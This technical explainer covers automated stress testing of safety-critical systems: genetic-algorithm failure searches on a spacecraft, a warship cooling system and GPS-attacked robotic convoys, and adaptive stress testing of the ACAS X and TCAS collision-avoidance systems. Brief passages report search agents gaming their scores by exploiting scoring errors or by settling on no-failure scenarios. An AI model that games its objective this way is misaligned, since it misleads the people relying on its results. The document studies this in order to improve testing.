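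Each new test of Dawn took about two hours on the mission's testbed, so the team first ran each scenario through ASPEN, a planning program that could determine within tens of seconds whether the spacecraft could reach the required conditions. They hoped to collect at least 1,000 tests in three months, but a bug in the testbed kept ending runs at random, and the campaign produced 94 scenarios in two weeks. The same test did not always give the same result, so the team reran the suspicious ones.

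To find the cause of the high scores, the team looked for genes that had become at least twice as common as expected by chance. They identified three apparent classes of flaw, two of which were in their own scripts. One script incorrectly assessed the spacecraft's radio link to Earth, and another applied too strict a rule about pointing relative to the Sun. The team was still investigating the third class, in which the spacecraft set up its hardware in ways that its operating rules define as risky, or failed to complete required steps.

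Barltrop and colleagues thought the script errors showed that the method works. The search had found real mistakes, but each one used up some of the very few tests available. A search agent raises the score by any means available, including by exploiting errors in how the score is calculated, so testers have to examine the worst runs before concluding that the system is at fault.

### Damage to a ship's cooling system

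Warships use chilled water to keep equipment from overheating. *Using Genetic Algorithms for Naval Subsystem Damage Assessment and Design Improvements* (McCubbin, Scheidt et al., 2007) tested a simulated chilled-water system whose software diagnoses damage from sensor readings and then reroutes the water. The researchers, from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) and the company Icosystem, used a genetic algorithm to choose any three pipes, valves, pumps or chillers to break. They excluded the equipment that used the water, because breaking it would have been a trivial way to achieve the algorithm's goal.

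In each of five runs, the algorithm found three components out of 70 whose loss shut everything down. Each run needed only about 750 simulations, although there are 54,740 possible sets of three. But fatal sets may not have been rare. If one set in 250 were fatal, 750 random picks would also have had a 95% chance of finding one.

The researchers then looked for failures that were both severe and likely to occur through ordinary wear. They told the algorithm to minimise this score:

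(1 + S) × T₁ × T₂ × …

S is the number of points for services still running, up to 57. Each failed component has a T value, the average number of days between failures of that type of component: 20 for a pump, 30 for a valve and 180 for a pipe. A severe failure lowers S, and a rare one raises the product of the T values.

With nothing broken, the score is 1 + 57 = 58. Breaking a pump multiplies the score by 20, so this lowers the score only if the services still running are worth less than 2 points. Breaking one pipe and two valves could shut down everything, but scored 180 × 30 × 30 = 162,000. In all five runs, the algorithm settled on the scenario in which nothing fails. Koren and Kochenderfer later described the same problem in adaptive stress testing.

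McCubbin and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring severity and likelihood separately and switching to NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm for problems with several objectives. It favours scenarios for which no other scenario is better on one objective without being worse on the other, a set called the *Pareto frontier*. The results included a joint failure of one pipe and one valve that cut the service score from 57 to 20. Engineers could then decide how much severity to trade for likelihood.

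The most useful finding was about the software and came from a separate genetic algorithm, which chose which of the system's 16 flow sensors to keep. It judged each choice by how well the system survived five simulated explosions, and found that two sensors worked better than all 16. After one of the explosions, the system lost every service with 16 sensors and none with two. The extra readings had led the diagnosis software to a wrong conclusion, and the controller had responded by shutting everything down, even though the explosion had not disabled the cooling system.

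A design chosen for its performance in five explosions may have new weaknesses elsewhere. The researchers therefore ran the damage search five more times on the two-sensor version, and none of the runs found damage that disabled the whole system. They suggested evolving damage and designs together in an arms race, an idea that combat modellers have also applied to simulated enemy forces.

### GPS attacks on an Army convoy

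Researchers at the University of Michigan have applied the method to the Army's robotic ground vehicles. Many robots run separate programs for tasks such as locating the vehicle and steering it, and these programs exchange messages through a shared framework called ROS 2. Hickey and colleagues placed an interceptor program between the senders and receivers to drop or alter messages at chosen moments.

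They demonstrated it in 2024 on a small vehicle simulator. Each test was a list of 23 numbers that set the start and destination, the maximum speed, the position and size of an obstacle, and the timing and content of the altered messages. The algorithm, again NSGA-II, had three objectives. The first was severity, which the researchers set at 1.0 for a software crash, 0.9 for a collision, 0.8 for a vehicle that stops moving, 0.6 for one that runs out of time and 0 for success. The second was a mixture of tests unlike those already tried. The third was an even mixture of the four kinds of failure, which they scored for each failed run as

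(1 − √|c/t − 0.25|)¹⁰

where c is the number of failures of the same kind in that generation and t is the total number of failures. The score is 1 if that kind makes up exactly a quarter of the failures. It falls to 0.08 if the share is 30%, and to 0.001 if it is half, so the algorithm has a strong incentive not to keep producing the same kind of failure.

The genetic algorithm ran 15 generations of 20 tests each. In the first generation, which was generated at random, many vehicles reached their destination despite the altered messages. In the last generation, none did, and the four kinds of failure were about equally common.

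Two years later, Hickey and Vlahopoulos, in *Unsupervised testing of autonomy software* (2026), applied the approach to the Robotics Technology Kernel, a complete set of driving software, in an Army-related simulation. A vehicle running the software had to follow a lead vehicle along a set path. The genetic algorithm could attack the follower's GPS by blocking the data, shifting the reported position by a constant amount, or making the position error grow over time. It set each attack's start time, duration and size.

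The researchers scored each run by comparing it with a run without any attack, using measures such as deviation from the path, excess speed and jerkiness. The software's normal behaviour served as the standard, so they did not have to work out an ideal response to every scenario. A flaw already present in the normal run therefore does not raise the score.

Some attacks made the follower stray from the path, fall too far behind or run out of time, while others let it complete the route but made it drive badly. By the last generation, an offset of as little as 1.1 metres, combined with a drift of 0.1 metres per second, caused a failure. If the two errors add up, the reported position is wrong by 4.1 metres after half a minute. Hickey and Vlahopoulos note that failures caused by drift resemble behaviour already seen in tests with GPS position errors, which makes them less likely to be a quirk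 of the simulator.

The search also found many more failure conditions than random changes to the data did, but it may not have found more flaws, since many slightly different GPS errors can expose the same weakness. The attacks were also simple, each defined by a few numbers, whereas an opponent sending false GPS signals could watch the convoy and adjust the signals as it moved.

### Thirty years of the same loop

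The algorithm has changed little. Patuxent River's first experiments in 1994 and Michigan's demonstration thirty years later both used a population of 20 and bred new tests from old ones in much the same way. What testers connect to the algorithm has changed more. At Patuxent River, a formula represented the system's weaknesses, while the Michigan researchers can attack a complete set of driving software without modifying it. Testers have also learned to pursue several objectives at once and to reward variety, so a search is less likely to return many versions of the same failure.

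Engineers still decide which faults the search may try and how to score them. The convoy search could reveal that the follower relies too heavily on GPS, but it could not have found a weakness in the cameras, because none of its three attacks involved them.

These searches also still handle likelihood poorly. When the APL researchers included it, their search at first favored scenarios in which nothing failed. The Michigan objectives leave it out, which is reasonable for a deliberate attack, since its frequency depends on the enemy. But for an ordinary GPS error, an engineer needs to know whether the failure would happen every week or once in the vehicle's lifetime before deciding what to repair first.

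## How adaptive stress testing finds the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing (AST) uses a search agent that first tries to cause a failure and then looks for the most probable way of causing one. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method to find encounters in which a prototype warning system let aircraft come too close together. Lee and colleagues later set out the full mathematics.

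### From a probability to a reward

A run starts in state s₀. At step t, the simulator is in state sₜ, and the search agent chooses a disturbance xₜ. The disturbance model gives p(xₜ | sₜ), a measure of how likely that disturbance is in that state. For a continuous quantity, such as wind speed, p is a *probability density*, meaning probability per unit of the quantity.

Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different steps are independent, apart from the influence of the current state. The likelihood of a run is then the product of the values for its steps, and the task is to

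maximise p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · … · p(xₙ₋₁ | sₙ₋₁), subject to sₙ being a failure state

Each search begins from one fixed state and looks for the most likely failure from there, regardless of how rare that state is.

Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, whereas this task is a product with a condition attached. Lee and colleagues therefore recast it as a Markov decision process, with the disturbances as the actions. The reward has three parts:

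| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The run ends in a failure | R_E, a constant of zero or more |
| The run ends safely | −d, where d is the miss distance |
| The run continues | log p(x \| s) |

The first two rows replace the condition. Testers who have no usable miss distance can substitute a large fixed penalty, but the search may then take much longer.

The third row replaces the product with a sum. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, log(a · b) = log a + log b, so the step rewards add up to the logarithm of the whole run's likelihood. Because a logarithm always rises when its input rises, the run with the highest sum also has the highest product. (Lee and colleagues attribute this step to the logarithm's convexity, but the logarithm is concave, and the step relies on it always increasing.) Logarithms also keep the numbers manageable. Fifty steps with a density of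 0.01 each have a product of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but their natural logarithms add up to about −230.

Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, but AST does not, because discounting would penalize an improbable gust less at the end of a run than at the beginning.

### Three runs compared

Suppose R_E is zero, the usual setting according to *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, and the agent has tried three runs of three steps each. Distances are in feet.

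| Run | Step densities | Product | Sum of logs | Final reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, safe by 300 feet | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.008 | −4.8 | −300 | −304.8 |
| B, failure | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 | 0.00005 | −9.9 | 0 | −9.9 |
| C, failure | 0.05, 0.05, 0.1 | 0.00025 | −8.3 | 0 | −8.3 |

Run C has the highest total. It is five times as likely as B, so its total is higher by 1.6, the logarithm of five. Without the log terms, B and C would tie at zero, and the agent would not learn to favor the more plausible failure. If the final reward were removed instead, A would have the highest total, and the agent would learn to produce ordinary runs with no failure.

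The result depends on the units of distance. In nautical miles, A's miss distance is only 0.05, so its total is −4.9, higher than that of either failure. Lee and colleagues therefore require the gap between R_E and −d to be large enough that any failure outscores any safe run. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) ensures this by subtracting a fixed penalty from every safe run's total, in addition to its distance. In its example of a car approaching a pedestrian, the fixed penalty is 100,000, far more than the likelihood terms could plausibly add up to.

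The standard reward ignores how severe a failure is. Two aircraft that pass 490 feet apart at the same altitude count the same as two that collide, so once the agent finds a failure, it can increase its reward only by finding a more likely one. The researchers who tested the flight management system changed the reward so that more severe failures also scored higher.

### Searching a simulator that hides its state

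Lee and colleagues received the collision-avoidance software from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a compiled program. It kept variables in memory from one moment to the next, and the testers could neither read nor set them. A search agent testing such a program cannot observe the state it would normally use to choose its actions, nor can it save a promising state and return to it later.

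They solved this by controlling the simulator's random numbers. A computer produces "random" numbers with a formula, and a starting value called the *seed* fixes the whole series. At each step, the search agent chooses a seed instead of a disturbance. The simulator uses the seed to draw a disturbance from p(x | s) and moves forward one step. It returns the density of that disturbance, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance. To return to an earlier moment, the agent restarts the simulator and replays the same seeds, so the list of seeds used so far can replace the hidden state.

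This works only if every random process in the simulator depends on the seed. The testbed for the Dawn spacecraft would not have qualified, because the same test did not always give the same result. The environment also cannot be a complete black box, because the method needs the densities. Lipkis and Agogino's *AdaStress*, a package released under NASA's open-source licence, lets testers either have it set seeds or expose the random variables for it to set directly.

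To choose the seeds, Lee and colleagues adapted *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method best known from programs that play Go. The search builds a tree whose root is the start of the run. Each branch is a seed, and each node is the list of seeds that leads to it. Every iteration simulates one complete run from the root.

At each node the algorithm first decides whether to try a new seed. If N is the number of visits to the node so far, it adds one whenever the node has fewer than

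k · N^α

seeds. This rule is called *progressive widening*. There are so many possible seeds that an algorithm that always drew a new one would almost never try the same seed twice, and so would not learn which ones lead to trouble. Lee and colleagues set k to 0.5 and α to 0.85, which allows about 25 seeds after 100 visits and about 177 after 1,000.

If the node already has enough seeds, the algorithm picks the one with the highest value of

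Q + c · √(ln N / n)

Here Q is the average total reward from this point onward in the runs that used the seed, n is the number of those runs, and c sets how strongly the algorithm favours seeds it has rarely tried. Lee and colleagues used c = 100. With that value, suppose a node has 100 visits, and one seed has averaged −40 over 30 runs while another has averaged −60 over 3 runs. The first scores −40 + 39 = −1 and the second scores −60 + 124 = 64, so the algorithm tries the second again even though its average is worse. If the second seed still averaged −60 after 30 runs, it would score −21, and the algorithm would choose the first.

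Eventually the run reaches a list of seeds that is not yet in the tree. The algorithm adds it as a new node and finishes the run with random seeds, a stage called the *rollout*. Random seeds produce disturbances with the probabilities given by the disturbance model, so a rollout is Monte Carlo sampling. When the run ends, the algorithm updates the average for each seed it chose on the way down the tree.

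Average rewards help guide the search, but the tester wants the single best run. A seed that led to nine wide misses and one collision has a poor average. The best run may also have come from a rollout, and the tree does not record a rollout's individual steps. The algorithm therefore stores the highest total reward found so far and the seeds that produced it, and returns those seeds at the end.

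Seeds 4,000 and 4,001 are no more likely to produce similar disturbances than any other two seeds, so the agent cannot select a slightly stronger gust directly. It has to draw seeds until one produces it. If a failure can only be caused by a single gust that occurs once in a million steps, a search of 2,000 runs will probably miss it. The method is better suited to failures that need several moderately unlikely disturbances in a row, because the agent can keep the first one and search for the second.

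In theory, the search converges on the best path as the number of runs grows without limit. Lee and colleagues used 1,000 to 3,000 runs per starting state in their main experiments, so a search that found only safe runs did not rule out a failure.

### Neural networks and Go-Explore

A tree search also starts from scratch for every new encounter. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) added a second search method, deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns to choose the disturbances. The network sets disturbances directly, so it can strengthen a gust gradually. A *recurrent* network, which carries memory from one step to the next, can partly make up for a hidden state.

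The best method depends on how much guidance the reward provides. In the crosswalk tests by Koren and Kochenderfer, the neural network found the most likely collision when the reward included the distance to the pedestrian, but found no collisions without it. Tree search still found collisions without the distance when the five-second runs were divided into 50 steps, but only Go-Explore found them when the runs were divided into 100.

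Go-Explore labels each point it saves with the time step and a rounded version of the disturbance. It returns to a point by replaying the disturbances that led there, then explores from there with random ones. It more often picks points that have led to high rewards or that it has seldom visited. The failures it finds tend to be less likely than they could be, so Koren and Kochenderfer added a second stage, the backward algorithm, which refines a failure already found.

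Testers can reuse a trained network to check each new version of a product. Sitorus and colleagues trained networks to steer two ships into the path of a third, which had collision-avoidance software on board. They trained and scored each network on the same 100 traffic situations. A recurrent network, which has memory, caused collisions in 68 of them. A network without memory caused 58 when trained with the same algorithm, and another caused 54 when trained with a different one. This is weak evidence that memory helps, because a gap of ten cases in 100 could be chance and the first two networks earned almost the same reward during training.

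Their results also give little information about likelihood. The reward favours smooth courses, but it scores smoothness with a bell-shaped curve rather than a model of how ships move in real traffic. It also guides the ships towards an interception. The scores therefore do not indicate how often such encounters happen at sea, though the collisions may look plausible.

AST looks for a single best failure regardless of the search method, and in Warner and colleagues' truck tests it kept repeating one pattern. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) makes the same criticism of falsification methods in general. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) describes the alternative method used in the truck tests, which is meant to sample from the whole distribution of failures.

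Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer see an advantage in finding the single most likely failure, because its likelihood is an upper bound on the likelihood of every other failure. But this holds only if the search has found the global maximum, and they warn that AST can converge to a local one. A more likely failure may then remain undiscovered, and anyone relying on the bound would be falsely reassured.

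### Finding where one system fails and another does not

Engineers who replace an old system with a new one want to know whether the new one fails in situations the old one handled. They could run AST on the new system and replay its failures on the old one, but because the search doesn't involve the old system, many of the failures it finds may be encounters that neither system could handle.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, search both at once. They run two copies of the simulator that differ only in the system under test, and feed both copies the same seeds. The reward adds five terms:

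- +R_E if the new system fails;
- −d₁ if the new system ends safely, where d₁ is its miss distance;
- −R_E if the old system fails;
- +d₂ if the old system ends safely, where d₂ is its miss distance;
- log p₁ + log p₂ at each step before the end, for the disturbances in the two copies.

If one copy finishes first, it stays in its final state and earns nothing more until the other has finished. Suppose that R_E is 1,000 and that a safe run by the new system misses by 300 feet and one by the old system by 400. Leaving out the log terms, the four possible outcomes score as follows:

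| New system | Old system | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Safe | 1,000 + 400 = 1,400 |
| Safe | Safe | −300 + 400 = 100 |
| Fails | Fails | 1,000 − 1,000 = 0 |
| Safe | Fails | −300 − 1,000 = −1,300 |

The size of R_E matters even more here than in ordinary AST. If the old system kept the aircraft 5,000 feet apart and the new one kept them 300 feet apart, the reward would be 4,700, which is more than the 1,400 for a real failure of the new system. R_E therefore has to be larger than the miss distances that occur in practice.

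The two simulators together behave like one larger simulator that takes seeds and returns a reward, so the tree search needs no changes. Lee and colleagues used the search to look for encounters in which ACAS X, the new collision-avoidance system, failed but TCAS, the system it was due to replace, did not.

With the same seed, both copies draw the same disturbances as long as the two systems behave the same way, because the copies are in the same state. Once one system issues a warning and the other does not, the states differ, and the same seed can produce different disturbances. Those disturbances may cause part of the difference in outcome, so an engineer should examine what happened after the two runs diverged before concluding that the new system is at fault.

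The likelihood term also differs from the one in ordinary AST. It adds the log-likelihoods from both copies, so it counts every disturbance before the divergence twice. The run with the highest combined likelihood may therefore not be the most likely failure of the new system that the old one avoids.

### Dependence on the disturbance model

In AST, "most likely" always means most likely under p, which is often a probability density. If wind speed has a density of 0.05 per metre per second near 10 metres per second, the chance that it falls within a band 0.1 metres per second wide around that speed is about 0.005, and the chance that it is exactly 10 metres per second is zero. A density can also exceed one. For example, a normally distributed sensor error with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres has a peak density of about 4 per metre.

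The product of many densities is easy to misread as a probability. In Lee and colleagues' study, one near mid-air collision had a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. They call this figure an "unnormalized measure" of likelihood, which is useful for comparing runs under one model. It does not mean that the collision would occur about five times in 10¹⁸ encounters.

Even under one model, the comparison is only reliable between runs of equal length, because changing the units can change how runs of different lengths rank. Suppose the sensor error has a density of 2 per metre at every step. A failure after three steps has a product of 2³ = 8, and a failure after five steps has 2⁵ = 32, so the longer run ranks first. The same density is 0.02 per centimetre, which gives products of 8 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.2 × 10⁻⁹, so the shorter run ranks first.

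Densities from different models cannot be compared. Lee and colleagues set up their two-aircraft encounters with a statistical model learned from radar records of American airspace. For three aircraft they used the Star model, which places the aircraft on a circle, all heading for the centre. One of the three-aircraft failures had a density of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, about a hundred billion times that of the two-aircraft failure above. This does not mean that near-collisions among three aircraft are that much more common, because the two models have different numbers of aircraft and different starting positions.

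To avoid units in their driving tests, Koren and Kochenderfer replaced the log density with the *Mahalanobis distance*, which for a single quantity is the number of standard deviations from the expected value. This changes how failures rank. One error of four standard deviations and two errors of two standard deviations each both reduce the agent's reward by 4. But under a bell-shaped distribution, the log density falls with the square of the distance, so the two smaller errors are about 55 times as likely. Squaring the distance would restore the correct ranking.

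If the disturbance model is wrong, AST may rank the failures it finds in the wrong order, but each is still a failure in the simulator that an engineer can learn from. In the three-run example, if the first disturbance in run B really has a density of 0.1 instead of 0.01, B's total rises from −9.9 to −7.6 and overtakes C's. Engineers who trusted the original model would have repaired the less likely failure first.

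Sometimes the error removes a failure from the search altogether. If the model gives a disturbance zero density, its logarithm is minus infinity, and no seed will produce it. Assuming independence can have nearly the same effect. For example, an altimeter might have a 5% chance of reading too high at any given step. If the errors are independent, ten high readings in a row have a probability of about 10⁻¹³, and a search agent will hardly ever pursue them. But if a real altimeter sticks once in a thousand flights, ten high readings in a row are about that common. Making "stuck" part of the simulator's state fixes this, because the fault's low probability is then counted once rather than at every step.

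A model can also make a failure look too likely. Several of the near-collisions Lee and colleagues found involved a pilot who suddenly climbed or dived towards another aircraft just before the two passed. Real collision-avoidance systems alert pilots to nearby traffic well before telling them to climb or descend, and a pilot who knows about the other aircraft is less likely to make such a mistake. The simulator did not model the effect of these alerts, so the researchers judged these failures even rarer than their densities suggested.

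## What adaptive stress testing found in aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS X, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, was the first large system that researchers examined with AST. The FAA developed it to replace TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which airliners have carried since the 1990s. Both systems are a last resort for when air traffic control and the pilots' lookout have failed to keep two aircraft apart.

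### How TCAS and ACAS X choose an advisory

Each system warns pilots in two stages. A traffic alert points out a nearby aircraft. If the danger grows, the system issues a *resolution advisory*, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, which tells the pilot to climb, descend, level off or hold the present vertical speed. When both aircraft carry a system, the one with the lower transponder address selects its advisory first and sends the other a message such as "do not climb", so that the aircraft don't both climb or both descend.

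TCAS chooses its advisories by following rules, as *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains. It extends both flight paths in straight lines and checks whether the aircraft will soon pass too close. If so, it works out where a climb and a descent would lead, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds. It picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, then the mildest advisory that gives enough. Earlier simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both pilots follow its advisories. But as traffic grew, TCAS produced more and more unnecessary alerts, and engineers found it hard to change one rule without disrupting the others.

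ACAS X uses a table of numbers instead. ACAS Xa, the version meant to replace TCAS, describes an encounter by the difference in altitude, the two vertical speeds, the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft are close horizontally. For each combination, the table gives a value to every possible advisory. Engineers compute the table backwards from the moment of collision, with a large penalty for a collision and smaller penalties for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. For each combination one step earlier, the computer averages over what might happen next under each advisory, stores the results, and moves back another step.

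This is a Markov decision process, so the designers of ACAS X used the same mathematics to prevent collisions as its testers used to find failures. The designers assumed that the other aircraft accelerates at random, with no tendency to move towards or away from its neighbour. The table gives the best response on average to this random movement, and AST searches for the specific movements for which that response fails.

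### The simulated encounters

Lee and colleagues simulated two aircraft with identical collision-avoidance software. They drew the starting positions from the Lincoln Laboratory encounter model, a statistical model built from American radar records, using a version that favours starts likely to lead to a near mid-air collision (NMAC). Each run lasted up to 50 simulated seconds.

When pilots had no advisory, the search agent controlled their changes of speed, vertical rate and heading. Pilots took five seconds to respond to a first advisory and three seconds to respond to a change. During the initial five-second delay, the search agent kept full control. Once an advisory took effect, the pilot followed it perfectly in the vertical direction, while the search agent still controlled turns and speed. The sensors had no noise.

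The disturbance model did not include a pilot who ignores an advisory altogether or an altimeter that reads 100 feet too high, so the search could not produce either case.

### Near-collisions between two aircraft

Of 100 starting points, 18 led to a near mid-air collision (NMAC). Lee and colleagues also compared tree search with plain Monte Carlo sampling, giving each the same computing time on a laptop. Tree search found more NMACs the longer it ran, while Monte Carlo sampling found none at any time limit they tried.

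The 18%, like the 94.6% in the truck tests, measures the performance of the search, not of ACAS X. The useful result for the developers was the list of ways in which ACAS X failed.

Several failures depended on the pilot's delay. In one, ACAS X issued a climb advisory to the higher aircraft, which was sound when it was given. But the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot reacted, so the pilot began the climb from below the other aircraft and flew towards it. ACAS X then reversed the advisory, but after a second delay the pilot responded too late, and the aircraft came within NMAC range 36 seconds into the run. A few seconds of delay matter because an aircraft descending at 2,000 feet per minute loses 167 feet in five seconds, which is more than the 100-foot vertical limit for an NMAC.

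In another run, a fast turn made the same problem worse. One aircraft turned at about one and a half times the standard rate while the other descended steeply. The turn shortened the time to closest approach. ACAS X, which has to estimate the other aircraft's course from its distance, bearing and altitude, did not attempt a reversal.

In other runs, the pilot used the five-second delay to manoeuvre against the advisory before complying. ACAS X resolved most of these cases, and the manoeuvre usually had to be very aggressive to cause an NMAC. The search also found sudden dives and climbs towards a passing aircraft. ACAS X could guard against these by intervening earlier, but it would then issue many more advisories in encounters that would have ended safely, and pilots stop trusting alerts when too many are needless.

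Few of the NMACs had a single cause. In the altitude-crossing case, the aircraft were also turning towards each other, and one had changed its vertical speed twice before the advisory.

### Three aircraft with conflicting instructions

With three aircraft, 25 of 100 searches ended in an NMAC, although each search used half as many runs as with two. The starting model, called Star, set the aircraft on courses that would meet after about 40 seconds without intervention. Such encounters are much harsher than ordinary traffic, so the higher rate does not by itself show that ACAS X performs worse with three aircraft. None of these NMACs involved the fast turns seen with two aircraft, and Lee and colleagues attributed their absence to the starting model.

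The most important discovery was a flaw in the coordination messages. Each pair of aircraft settles which of the two will go up and which will go down, without reference to the third. Call the aircraft A, B and C. Usually the three agreements fit together:

- A goes above B, and A goes above C;
- B goes above C.

A climbs, C descends, and B, which has one instruction to go up and one to go down, stays level while the others move around it. But the agreements can also form a circle:

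- A goes above B;
- B goes above C;
- C goes above A.

Each agreement makes sense for its own pair, but the aircraft cannot follow them all because each one now has one instruction to go up and one to go down. In the runs that AST found, ACAS X gave all three aircraft a special "multithreat" advisory with the same vertical rate. The pilots obeyed, and the aircraft closed in horizontally without gaining any vertical separation. In the published example, an NMAC occurred at 38 seconds.

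The ACAS X team already knew of this problem when the researchers reported it. It can arise whenever three or more aircraft coordinate in pairs. TCAS has it too, and both development teams were working on it. The search found this known fault without using any information about how the software worked, which is fairly good evidence that it can find real design flaws and not just unlucky flying.

In another three-aircraft failure, one aircraft had a second below it and a third descending from above. Lee and colleagues doubted that any advisory would have resolved the encounter satisfactorily. AST cannot distinguish a system's mistakes from situations that no system could survive, so someone has to examine each case.

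### ACAS X against TCAS

Differential AST deals with part of that difficulty by searching for encounters in which ACAS X fails and TCAS does not, since a failure that TCAS prevents was evidently avoidable. Lee and colleagues ran it from 2,700 two-aircraft starting points. Each search returned its ten best runs and took three hours on one processor, for a total of about 11 months of processor time. They then searched for the reverse, encounters in which TCAS failed and ACAS X did not.

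| | ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | TCAS fails, ACAS X does not |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points searched | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Runs returned | 27,000 | 27,000 |
| Runs with an NMAC | 28 | 39 |
| Starting points that produced one | 10 | 22 |

When ACAS X did worse than TCAS, it was mostly because it alerted later. In one encounter, an aircraft turned while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. TCAS warned both pilots earlier and kept the aircraft apart, while ACAS X issued its advisory to level off too late for the climbing aircraft to do so. In another, the aircraft turned tightly towards each other, and ACAS X issued its advisories nine seconds before the NMAC. The pilots took five of those seconds to respond.

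In a third encounter, ACAS X's own advisories caused the failure. Two aircraft were approaching each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X issued advisories for both pilots to level off, but the aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilots could do so. ACAS X then strengthened the advisories in the original direction, which now brought the aircraft back together. In the same simulation with TCAS, the system issued no advisory, and the aircraft passed safely.

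Late alerting is a drawback of a deliberate design choice. Under the ACAS X table, the system often waits when two aircraft are near the same altitude, until it is clear which will end up above the other. On one large set of simulated encounters that Lee and colleagues cite, ACAS X issued 52% fewer alerts than TCAS.

TCAS failed in a different way. In one encounter, each advisory was out of date by the time the pilots followed it. Two aircraft approached almost head-on at nearly the same altitude. TCAS issued its first advisories just as they crossed, so the pilots' responses steered the aircraft back towards each other. TCAS reversed the advisories, but the aircraft crossed again before the pilots responded. The reversed manoeuvres then caused a third crossing, this time within NMAC range.

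Poor measurements probably contributed. TCAS has to infer the other aircraft's vertical speed from reported altitudes, which come in steps of 25 feet. If an aircraft climbs at 10 feet per second, its reported altitude changes only every two and a half seconds. ACAS X uses a better filter to estimate the motion in between. In the same encounter, it was slightly quicker than TCAS to tell the aircraft to cross, and it kept to that advice.

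The search produced 39% more NMACs for TCAS than for ACAS X, in line with earlier Monte Carlo studies. Lee and colleagues found this reassuring, but the figure deserves less weight than they gave it, because the ten runs returned from one starting point can be near copies of one another. Starting points are the better unit to count, and they favour ACAS X more strongly, by 22 to 10. If the two systems were equally easy to break, though, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 20.

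The counts also do not measure risk, and they would probably rise with a longer search. The evidence that ACAS X is safer comes from Monte Carlo studies, which do estimate rates. In three sets of simulated encounters, ranging in size from 100,000 to 75 million, ACAS X lowered the probability of an NMAC by between 17% and 54%. The differential search described the encounters where an airline would be worse off after changing systems, which those averages could not do.

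### The certification case

The researchers sent their findings to the ACAS X developers while they were still changing the software. The results then became part of the certification case. RTCA, the American body that writes standards for aviation electronics, accepted ACAS X in September 2018.

The list of failures from AST helped ACAS X win approval because nobody expected the system to prevent every NMAC, and the people approving it wanted to know what the remaining ones looked like. AST was one piece of evidence among many. Katz and colleagues also describe 15 months of tuning against simulations, 279 scripted encounters with real aircraft and a nine-month trial across the United States. Other teams used formal verification, generally on core parts of the system.

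The findings depended heavily on expert judgement of which failures mattered. Lee and colleagues concluded that all 28 differential failures of ACAS X were operationally rare. In that study they also penalised runs in which a pilot accelerated hard against an advisory, because the developers already knew about those failures and wanted to see others.

The densities do not always support the judgement. The failure with the fast climbing turn had a density of 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, by far the highest among the published differential examples, yet the researchers still called such manoeuvres very rare. They may well be right, since the density leaves out how unusual the starting position is, but they based that judgement on knowledge of how pilots fly, not on the search. Pilots rarely dive at a passing aircraft because they have no reason to, so the judgement holds only if nobody is trying to cause a collision.

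### Real pilots and real altimeters

AST assumed that pilots follow advisories, but real pilots often don't. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (2023), a paper from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), cites an analysis of 80,955 encounters around large American airports in which the first advisory was to climb or descend. Pilots followed it 62% of the time. Some had a good reason not to, since the most common explanation in a worldwide survey was that the crew could see the other aircraft.

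Conventional validation allows for disobedience with a simple formula. If R is the probability that a pilot responds, then

P(NMAC) = R · P(both respond) + (1 − R) · P(one does not)

where the two P terms on the right stand for the probability of an NMAC in each case. The formula leaves out encounters in which neither pilot responds. If R is 0.62 and the two crews decide independently, both respond in only 38% of encounters, exactly one responds in 47%, and neither does in 14%. The formula gives those cases weights of 62%, 38% and zero.

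The NLR researchers instead simulated each encounter many times, with random sensor errors and random variation in the pilots. Their estimates of NMAC probability were often higher than the conventional ones. In *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, Stroeve traces the gap to the treatment of altimeters rather than to the pilots.

The usual method simulates an encounter with perfect altimeters, then adds a random error to the vertical distance at which the aircraft passed. This misses cases where a wrong altitude changes the advisory. In one of Stroeve's examples, ACAS Xa first advised a pilot to keep descending, then to climb, and the aircraft passed 1,376 feet apart vertically. With small sensor errors, the system sometimes advised the pilot to descend faster, and the encounter ended in a near mid-air collision (NMAC). The combined altimeter error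 had a standard deviation of 76 feet. The usual method would have counted the encounter as safe, because an error added to the 1,376 feet would have to be nearly 17 standard deviations to produce an NMAC.

For encounters in which aircraft turned but kept a steady vertical speed, the full simulation raised the estimated NMAC probability by 63% for ACAS Xa and by 5.6% for TCAS. The 63% increase is relative to a small starting probability, since ACAS Xa handles most of these encounters well. When aircraft changed vertical speed but did not turn, the increases were 20% for ACAS Xa and 8% for TCAS. Stroeve suggests that tuning ACAS Xa in simulations that used the simpler method may have made it less robust to altimeter errors without the designers noticing. They could not have found this problem with AST, because its simulations assumed perfect sensors.

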